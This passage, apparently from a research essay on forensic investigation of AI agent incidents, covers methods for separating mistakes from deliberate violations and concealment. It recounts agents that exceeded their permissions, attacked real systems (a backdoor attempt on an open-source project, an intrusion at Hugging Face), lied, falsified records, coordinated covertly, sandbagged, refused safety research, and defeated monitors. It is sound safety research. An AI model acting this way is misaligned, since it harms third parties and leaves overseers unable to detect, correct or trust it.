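| State that there are no legal problems, or that investors will not lose money | About 55% |
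| Remove several of the main factors together | About 3% |
| Replace the whole review with mundane content | 0% |

Ethics was the largest single cause, but it can't have been the only one, because the recipient of the email also mattered. When the content was the same, Kimi K2.5 gave a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to a landlord. If ethics were the only cause, the model should have warned the regulator more often. The pattern suggests that it was partly protecting people who were about to make a financial decision without the facts.

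The model's own explanations would have been misleading. When the researchers made it justify each edit to the email, it cited protecting investors in 97% of cases and legal compliance in 96%, but ethical concerns in only 84%. Yet removing ethical concerns had the largest effect.

Kimi K2.5 often recognised that its instructions were to make the pitch as compelling as possible and that a warning would work against them, so this behaviour was neither confusion nor laziness. Whether it was a knowing violation depends on whether warning investors about such a client is harmful, which reruns can't show.

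### Suspicious readings that later changed

AISI tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with certain safety tasks. They cited concerns about the direction of the research, their involvement in their own training, or the scope of the changes.

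The pattern is suspicious because, according to the essay, some of the refused work aimed to make AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves. A model that wanted to protect itself or its successors might refuse that work. Anthropic later investigated similar refusals while assessing Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have mistaken the request for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules. Developers train models to refuse jailbreaks, so on this reading the model applied ordinary caution where it wasn't needed.

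The newer explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because Anthropic studied a later model and similar cases, not the original model and cases. The two explanations also predict different behavior. If the model refuses because the request looks like a jailbreak, it should help more often when given good evidence that the request comes from real safety researchers, and it should also refuse equally odd requests unrelated to AI. If it is protecting itself, proof of who is asking should make little difference, and most of its refusals should involve work that would change models like itself.

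A revised account can also make a model look worse. Anthropic first said that its models attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation, which would make the attacks mistakes. After its reruns, Anthropic called the behaviour misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness. For example, when Claude Mythos 5 saw signs that the internet was real, it several times remarked that its plan would succeed either way. A model that had sincerely concluded it was in a simulation would have had little need to say this.

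Biased reasoning has features of both a mistake and a knowing violation. The model reaches a belief that would excuse it, but does so by discounting evidence it would otherwise accept. Anthropic describes an earlier example in which Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a business test, though it had previously called the practice unethical. When choosing a remedy, investigators can treat such cases much like knowing violations, because the model may simply explain away any better information it is given.

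### How a rerun can mislead

All of these conclusions depend on reruns that change only what the investigator meant to change. That is difficult with language models, because every word in a prompt can affect how the model interprets the rest. The change can also be incomplete. In R1's maths test, the researchers clarified what they wanted, but in many runs R1 still read the documentation as an order. An investigator who looked only at the rate might have concluded that R1 understood the request and was defying it.

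A change made to test one cause of a behavior can also introduce another. To find out whether Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the secret-number task because it was under evaluation, Singh and colleagues presented the task as a casual guessing game instead. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning showed that the casual version had led it to look for a hidden trick, as in a hacking puzzle, which probably increased cheating. Removing the evaluation setting alone may therefore reduce cheating by more than the 20 points observed.

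The same problem may affect one of the essay's ten benign cases. The researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking some practice problems and asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt, but it stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers read the change as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But a model that has to write this down every turn might also think someone is checking, and a deliberate cheat might stop for that reason. A better test would give the same reminder privately in half of the runs and tell the model in the other half that a supervisor will read its answers.

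One cause can also hide another. Changing the company's location in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi K2.5's whistleblowing rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers and a hint that the company was misleading investors, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Someone who had tested the country only with those cues in place would have dismissed it as a cause.

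More experiments can help with these problems, and automating them is now cheap. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI investigator finds odd behaviour in a model's answers, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures the effect of each edit. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one, Gemma 3 wrongly described the output of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested that they were the limits of its range. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

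In another of the paper's hand-picked examples, a model invented a file name when it needed one to use a tool. The cause was a rule in its system prompt to reply with "NO other text", which left it no way to say that the file was missing. Without the rule, it pointed this out. The invented name could easily have looked like deception.

Karvonen and colleagues trust their measurements of whether an edit changed the behaviour more than their written explanations, many of which they assume are partly wrong or miss an important cause. When they build a test set from the results, they filter out edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts with trivial rewording. An incident investigator can likewise report the rates from each rerun separately from the motive inferred from them.

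They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace reruns. An AI predictor had to judge whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. One tool's output explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into models, but that behaviour tends to leave unusual traces. The result is discouraging because investigators would need such tools most for incidents they can't rerun.

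### Whether a model has a motive to find

"Laziness" and "self-preservation", which have served as explanations so far, may not apply to a language model the way they do to a person. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits Jack Lindsey with most of its discussion of this problem. A model might hold a belief at one point in its text and not at another, or one part of it might produce an action while another part represents disapproval of it. In either case, it is unclear what it would mean to say the model knew the action was wrong.

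The researchers treat a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. On this definition, calling Kimi K2 Thinking lazy means that it takes more shortcuts when a task involves more work, and implies that it will do the same in other tasks. This claim doesn't require deciding whether Kimi feels reluctant. It is also easy to test, because a model that took shortcuts only around type checkers would not be lazy in this sense.

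Some motives that pass this test are unlike human ones. In one of the earlier post's environments, a model finds a note from a previous copy of itself. The copy had discovered that an evaluation was for autonomous weapons and had secretly made it too easy. When someone later asked whether anything about the evaluation was suspicious, DeepSeek R1 lied in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a human employee. Other models showed much smaller differences.

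R1 probably wasn't just trusting its own copy more than an employee, because it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). When the researchers regenerated parts of R1's reasoning and rejected any sentence about who had written the note, the lying fell to 33%. They tentatively conclude that R1 was mainly trying to be consistent with its earlier self. It must have had other reasons too, since a third of the runs still ended in a lie. An investigator who considered only human motives might have concluded that R1 lied because it objected to weapons, although the weapons were the same in both versions.

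A reader of the post objected to searching for motives at all. He noted that Kimi K2 Thinking called reading the secret-number file legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own run, but never when it viewed the run from outside. He argued that there is therefore no fixed fact about what Kimi "really" thinks. In his view, a situation activates one of several patterns of reasoning, and investigators should ask which pattern was active and how easily it changes.

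For many purposes the two approaches lead to the same experiments, and a company deciding whether to keep using an agent needs to know when it will misbehave more than why. But the distinction between a mistake and a knowing violation remains. If the invoice agent logs in even when the key carries another firm's name, labeling the key more clearly will not protect that firm, however one describes the agent's state of mind.

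Asking the model probably won't settle whether it made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well. The comparison covered only two small models, but it gives no sign that they have any knowledge of what causes their behaviour that an outsider lacks.

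### Benign findings and innocent excuses

The essay's ten cases of alarming behaviour with benign explanations are a useful warning against jumping to conclusions. They don't show how often alarming behaviour is benign, because the researchers collected them to illustrate that warning. An investigator who treated them as a representative sample would start by assuming that a violation was very unlikely, and might dismiss a real one.

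In that list, "benign" also covers a wide range of behaviour. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview used methods its users would not have endorsed, and Anthropic traced this to an excessive drive to finish the task that outweighed the risks. That explanation rules out a hidden plot, but a model that recognises a risk to its user and goes ahead has not simply made a mistake.

The method has had little testing on guilty models. The reader who objected to the search for motives also pointed out that every investigation in the earlier post ended in something less alarming than the original behaviour. This could mean that today's models are mostly harmless, or that the method is better suited to finding innocent explanations than to detecting bad intent. Researchers can't tell which is true without cases in which they already know that the model is guilty.

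Singh and colleagues propose taking two models that do the same harmful thing, one deliberately and one by mistake, and testing whether an investigation incriminates only the first. In a rough version they tried, a model has to repay a friend by email address. The guilty model has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs by one letter. For the innocent model, the researchers let it make the payment normally, then edited its record to show the wrong address throughout. Both records end with money going to the wrong person, and a good investigator should be able to tell which model meant to send it there.

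Mistakes and knowing violations will be harder to tell apart as models become more capable. A model trying to do harm without being punished would do best to act when it had an innocent excuse, such as ambiguous instructions or a broken tool. Forensic investigators tend to find a mistake in those same conditions. The critic in the o3 dispute expects models to get away with apparent confusion increasingly often, particularly if companies readily accept it as an excuse.

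When a single run is too unclear to interpret, the essay suggests looking for patterns across many incidents. Honest confusion should sometimes lead a model to do extra work or make itself look worse. If a model's misunderstandings nearly always save it effort or improve its score, and are more common when nobody is checking, confusion is a much less likely explanation. Investigators can see such a pattern only if the company has kept records of minor incidents as well as serious ones.

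## Evidence that the model hid what it did

A model that knowingly breaks a rule may still report it openly, as Kimi K3 usually did in Ozer and Nti's experiment. Concealment therefore needs evidence of its own, and investigators have to show three things:

1. The model had the relevant information when it wrote its report or took the suspicious step.
2. What it did or left out gave a person or an automated check a false picture of events.
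3. The false picture served a purpose, such as getting a pass, keeping access or avoiding an objection.

In the invoice case, the first point would fail if the harness had replaced the early part of the run with a summary that didn't mention the login. The second would fail if the agent had attached a full list of its commands to the report. The third would fail if the agent had left out the login only because its instructions limited the report to three sentences.

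The third point is usually the hardest to prove, because it depends on how the model behaves in other runs. If the agent omits the login when admitting it would make it fail, but mentions it when there is no penalty for doing so, then for an investigator's purposes the omission serves a purpose, even if the model feels no guilt or fear.

### Who was misled

| Audience | Example | What the agent may gain |
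|---|---|---|
| A scorer | A program that prints the expected totals without reading any invoices | A pass |
| A security filter | A harmful step presented as routine maintenance | Freedom to continue |
| An outsider | A message sent under a false name | Cooperation or access |
| Human overseers | A report that leaves out the stolen login | No objection and no correction |

Investigators need separate evidence that a model hid what it did from tests, from users and from overseers. Kimi K3 passed tests by cheating, but this was poor evidence that it would deceive the user. Concealment from overseers is the most serious kind for a developer, because every remedy depends on someone finding out what happened.

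One act can also mislead several audiences. A falsified transcript entry, like those in the Hugging Face incident, might fool a filter at the time and a human reader weeks later. To learn which audience the agent meant to mislead, investigators can look for a mention of the target in its reasoning, or rerun the task without the filter and see whether the agent still falsifies the entry.

### Omissions, false statements and altered records

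An incomplete report is the weakest evidence of concealment. Every report leaves something out, and the agent may have been brief or careless, or may have thought the login unimportant.

A false statement, such as "I used only files on this machine", is stronger evidence of concealment, but models also make false statements by accident. For example, Claude's false claims about stolen credentials in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign may have been errors. Accident is less likely if the statement contradicts something the agent read a few steps earlier. It is also less likely if the agent's errors all make it look better, because an agent that is merely unreliable should sometimes report a violation it didn't commit.

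An altered record is usually the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, because the agent had to take extra steps to produce it. But agents also delete temporary files and tidy up code as part of ordinary work, so investigators should check whether the agent removed only the incriminating entries, and whether it did so just after someone raised the alarm.

### Four tests for concealment

The first test is to compare the agent's report with independent logs. Investigators list the facts that the report's reader would have wanted to know and mark each one as disclosed, omitted or contradicted. For each omission or contradiction, they check whether the fact was still in the agent's context when it wrote the report. This test can establish that the report was incomplete or false and that the agent had the correct information, but it provides little evidence about the agent's purpose.

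For purpose, investigators can vary how much scrutiny the agent expects. A notice that an engineer will check the report could push the agent either way. If the engineer sees only the report, the agent has a reason to leave the login out, but if the engineer also has the network log, a lie is likely to fail. It is better to vary the reader's attitude and the reader's access to the logs separately:

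| What the agent learns about its reader | Prediction if it is concealing | Prediction if it is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind the login, can't see the logs | Reports it | Omits it at its usual rate |
| Doesn't mind the login, can see the logs | Reports it | Omits it at its usual rate |
| Would object, can't see the logs | Omits it | Omits it at its usual rate |
| Would object, can see the logs | Mostly reports it | Omits it at its usual rate |

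A third test is to question the model and check whether its answers depend on who it expects to see them. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, Anthropic asked copies of the model whether its actions might have caused harm. The copies were more willing to admit this when told that no outside observer would see their answers. This is some evidence that the model adjusts its account to its audience, but the copies may also have taken the promise of privacy as an invitation to speculate. Asking the same questions about a harmless action would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that was only speculating should also admit to more harm there when promised privacy.

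Questioning a model is better at showing what it could recognise than what it was hiding. In AISI's simulated copies of its July test, Mythos 5 was about to attack a maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of past events to add signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

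This is strong evidence that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it was concealing anything, because it gave the correct answer when asked. Five of the six other models in the experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. For some of them, the result depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

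The fourth test examines the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. Researchers can search these numbers for signs of a concept the model hasn't written down, or alter them to make it answer differently. Anthropic said its analysis of Mythos 5 "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

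### Which auditing methods work

These methods are hard to judge on real incidents because nobody knows for certain what the model was hiding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one copy favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems and presented them as complete.

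The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours with either sample conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two different methods. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was correct, and the investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

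| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters internal activity to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

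In the three most successful methods, a second AI model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because it underused them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never used it.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering was especially harmful because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed those false leads. A confession obtained through steering is therefore poor evidence against a model.

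The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool beat ordinary chat on this group by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real model most resembles, so even the 58% figure may be optimistic.

One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The method found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An incident investigator who varies how closely a model is watched could similarly miss concealment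 by never testing the audience that triggers it.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in training. But an incident investigator has an easier job in one respect, because they already know which act the model may have hidden.

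Sometimes the model is unavailable, as it was after the Hugging Face intrusion. One proposal is to audit a distilled copy, a second model trained on the first one's transcripts to behave like it. *AuditBench* provides some evidence that this could work, since training on sample conversations did pass on the planted behaviours. But the copy may not acquire a behaviour that the transcripts don't show, so finding nothing in the copy would be weak evidence about the original.

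### When the chain of thought is good evidence

The chain of thought is most useful when it contains a plan to mislead someone and the model then carries it out. Investigators can confirm each step in the logs, and a model has little reason to invent a plan that makes it look guilty.

A model's written reasoning is also useful evidence when the concealment would have been difficult. METR concluded in early 2026 that monitoring the reasoning of the most advanced models was likely to work, because they relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Information about their design showed that each company's best model could not complete a long chain of dependent steps without writing it down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable.

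A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Investigators can therefore expect an elaborate cover-up to leave written planning, and a complete transcript without any is evidence against such a cover-up. Leaving a login out of a report takes no planning, so a lack of written planning is very weak evidence that the model didn't hide the login. METR's conclusion also applies only to models that still need to write their reasoning down.

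Models often don't mention harm even when they can recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models considered harm to real people or systems at any point in their reasoning in 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. The same models recognised the danger when asked, so an investigator would often have been wrong to take silence in the other runs as proof that they didn't understand it.

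The chain of thought is least reliable when it excuses the model. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models used when answering whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested, and in every model, all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

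Reasoning like this can also mislead a monitor, as it did when Anthropic tried its new one on the Mythos 5 package incident. That alone does not show concealment. There is evidence that the model could interpret the signs correctly, but none that it wrote those arguments to influence a monitor. They may only have helped it continue the task. Anthropic says it found no attempt to evade oversight in any of its four incidents.

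Investigators should also get the model's original reasoning, because a summary may omit a brief remark that matters. Even the original can be hard to use if the model often recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

### Sandbagging and weak elicitation

If an earlier test found the model incapable of something it then did in the incident, the model may have deliberately underperformed on the test (sandbagging). The other main possibility is that the testers failed to draw out the ability (weak elicitation), in which case nobody was hiding anything and the testers need to improve their methods.

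| Change to the test | Prediction if elicitation was weak | Prediction if the model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more tokens and better tools | The score rises | The score may stay low |
| Remove the bad consequences of a high score | Little change | The score rises |
| Set the same problem as ordinary work, with the same tools | The model still struggles | The model does much better |
| Briefly train the model on similar problems | A modest gain | A sudden large gain, because the ability was already there |

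Deliberate underperformance doesn't always involve deception. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged on its maths test, but it disclosed this in its reasoning and may have been trying to do what the user wanted.

A score below chance can be evidence that a model deliberately underperformed. On 40 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random should get about ten right and has only a 0.5% probability of getting three or fewer. A score that low suggests that the model could identify many of the correct answers and avoided them. A wrong answer key could also produce such a score, so investigators should check the key first. This test would miss a more capable model that aimed for a believable score.

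Asking questions may not be enough to catch such a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors could not identify sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone.

### What a clean search proves

Suppose investigators put the probability of concealment at 20% before they search for it. Their search would catch 60% of real concealment and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

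P(concealment | nothing found) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

A search that would catch 95% of concealment leaves:

P(concealment | nothing found) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1%

The first result still leaves a chance of about one in eleven, which may be too high for a company deciding whether to give the agent access to customers' systems.

The best source for the catch rate is a set of planted cases like those in *AuditBench*. If a search finds 12 of 20 planted examples, its measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The remaining probability of concealment would then be between about 5% and 14%. If real concealment is harder to find than the planted kind, that probability would be higher.

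Repeating a search that found nothing helps only if the second search can catch what the first one missed. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the model hid something, and each search catches 60% of such cases. If the first search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, it falls to about 4%. But if the second search uses the same method and has the same blind spots, the chance stays at about 9%.

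The number of transcripts searched doesn't show what share of incidents the search would catch. After its July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's first search was larger and still missed one of the company's four incidents.

### METR's incident collection

METR's catalogue of agent incidents scores overreach and deceptiveness separately. The deceptiveness scale covers steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. METR's examples include lying to users, discouraging them from investigating a falsehood, erasing evidence and choosing a method because it is less likely to be detected. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and says so would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. The scores would be reversed for an agent that stays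 within its permissions but claims to have finished work it never did.

METR assigns tiers for deceptiveness the same way it does for overreach, but ranks cases within a tier by how hard the deception would be to discover reliably. The score therefore measures how well the deception would work, not how strong the evidence of intent is. A clumsy lie can score low even when the agent's reasoning clearly shows that the agent meant to deceive.

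Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR says routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But the collection would be unlikely to contain a successful cover-up, because an agent that had erased its traces well enough would have left nothing for METR or the companies to find.

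### AISI's July 2026 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an unusually clear case of an agent deceiving people outside the test. In 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The counts of 17 actions for Mythos 5 and 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that Mythos 5 was more than eight times as likely to misbehave. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that these are counts, not rates, and that AISI hasn't established that the two models faced matching conditions. Most of the actions came from one agent. Counting runs instead gives 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents used what others had left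 online.

The main agent had to break into a simulated company network. It searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a real software project whose name happened to match a keyword. It spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into that project, hidden alongside a working bug fix. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and rewrote the public history of its change to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to iTnews, it later replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

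The agent's conduct toward the people it was dealing with meets all three elements of concealment. It had the information, because it had written the malicious code. Its denial was false, and it altered the record by rewriting the history. Its reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces in summary from AISI's technical report, shows the purpose. The agent planned to post the second account's message a few minutes after its own denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

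It is less clear whether the agent believed these people were real. At one point it reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If so, its lies are weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it believed to be real. Later reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues reduce this doubt, because Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it could say that the maintainer was real.

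Experts also disagree about how much the task itself explains. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, answers that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when they look useful, even though the companies have strong incentives to prevent it. Mitchell's point explains some of the deception, because tricking people is a standard part of hacking. But AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, and in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

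There is little evidence that the agent was also hiding from AISI. AISI reports that the agent lied to the maintainers, other users of the site and other AI tools, but reports no lies to its own staff. AISI could read the reasoning that contained the agent's plans, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The agent did use an anonymity network, which looks like an attempt to hide, but AISI says this was to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the traffic set off AISI's security alarm.

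The agent may have had no occasion to deceive its overseers. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and the agent's denials began only after an outsider accused it. A fairer test would let the agent carry out the attack in a simulation, then have its operator ask what it had done on the internet. Investigators could compare its answer with the logs, and repeat the question with an operator who claims to have read the logs already.

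## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, tested against all four explanations

In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI says its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

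The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must capture a flag by exploiting a specified flaw in a piece of software. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From the first warnings to the August reports

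| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave notes for one another in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, and use the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| June 26–27 | Agents working on ExploitGym gain administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the run continue. |
| July 4–7 | The agents' traffic brings down the store. OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the store and restarts the tests. |
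| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by another route and set up a new message board. |
| July 10–13 | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials online, break in and spread until Hugging Face cuts them off. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face. |
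| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved. |
| July 29 – August 16 | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research make three visits to OpenAI. |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports. |

OpenAI found the connection a week after the attack ended, while investigating a different attack. The July 19 alert was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff traced that activity to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

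Responders had seen the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or its significance when tests resumed on July 7. It also says the monitoring it now runs on models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI revised that monitoring after the incident, so success on this case is weak evidence that it would catch a different incident.

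### How METR and Redwood investigated

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was any of them intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
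4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they take active steps to hide what they did?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI added the seventh question. The agreement excluded three topics that appear in METR's general proposal for such inquiries: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the May message boards and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's systems.

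OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a broad description of the inquiry's terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

The inquiry was supposed to last two days, and its findings would have been worse if it had. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, the researchers tried to find the agents that had written a random sample of messages from the board. For 15 messages about Hugging Face, they found only three authors. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

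On the last visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. This time, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a probable author for six more. They learned only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions.

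People could not read all of this material in six days. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. One analyst never clearly said that this was deceptive, and another suggested that the first had made the act sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

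GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Their account is most reliable where they could check the raw records themselves, as with many individual messages, and least reliable on how common a motive or behaviour was.

### Misuse: who set the goal

There is strong evidence that no person ordered the attack. The harmful goal, narrowly stated, was to get into Hugging Face's private systems, and posts on the board trace it back to an agent that asked for credentials. Wijk and colleagues date that request to the morning of July 9. The agent had concluded that its own task was impossible, then found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing records of another model's attempts at similar tasks. It asked whether anyone on the board had a login. Credentials appeared there on July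 10, and hundreds of agents joined in on July 11 after a different agent posted a working method.

Under the official instructions, each agent had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI staff created the conditions for the attack, for example by restarting the tests on July 7, but there is no sign that any of them wanted or expected it.

The agents also assigned one another work, which makes the source of the goal less obvious in some transcripts. One long-running agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. An investigator who read only one of those nine transcripts would see an agent following instructions from somewhere else.

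For that agent, this resembles prompt injection, since text from an unverified source changed what it did. The same defence would help, and OpenAI says it will train its models to be more careful with messages from unverified channels. But misuse requires a person, and these orders trace back to other agents with their own test tasks.

Orders also explain only part of the participation. AI analysts labelled the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour of recruitment, and classed 25 as a direct assignment or a division of labour. Agents could also refuse. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

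OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels. Some agents may therefore have treated requests from strangers as legitimate work. This would make them less clearly at fault for helping one another, but Hugging Face would still not have been an authorised target.

A person could in principle have posted on the board, because it could not reliably confirm who was writing. The researchers found a probable author for 99 of the 100 messages they sampled. At 95% confidence, up to about 5% of messages could have come from outside the transcripts, or roughly 3,000 of the 63,000 that were not files. Agents missing from the transcripts are a much more likely source than a human intruder, who would have needed access to OpenAI's internal package store. Neither report describes a specific check for a human intruder.

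### Evaluation error: impossible tasks and an imaginary check

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The two figures are compatible because an agent could have captured a flag through another flaw and still passed.

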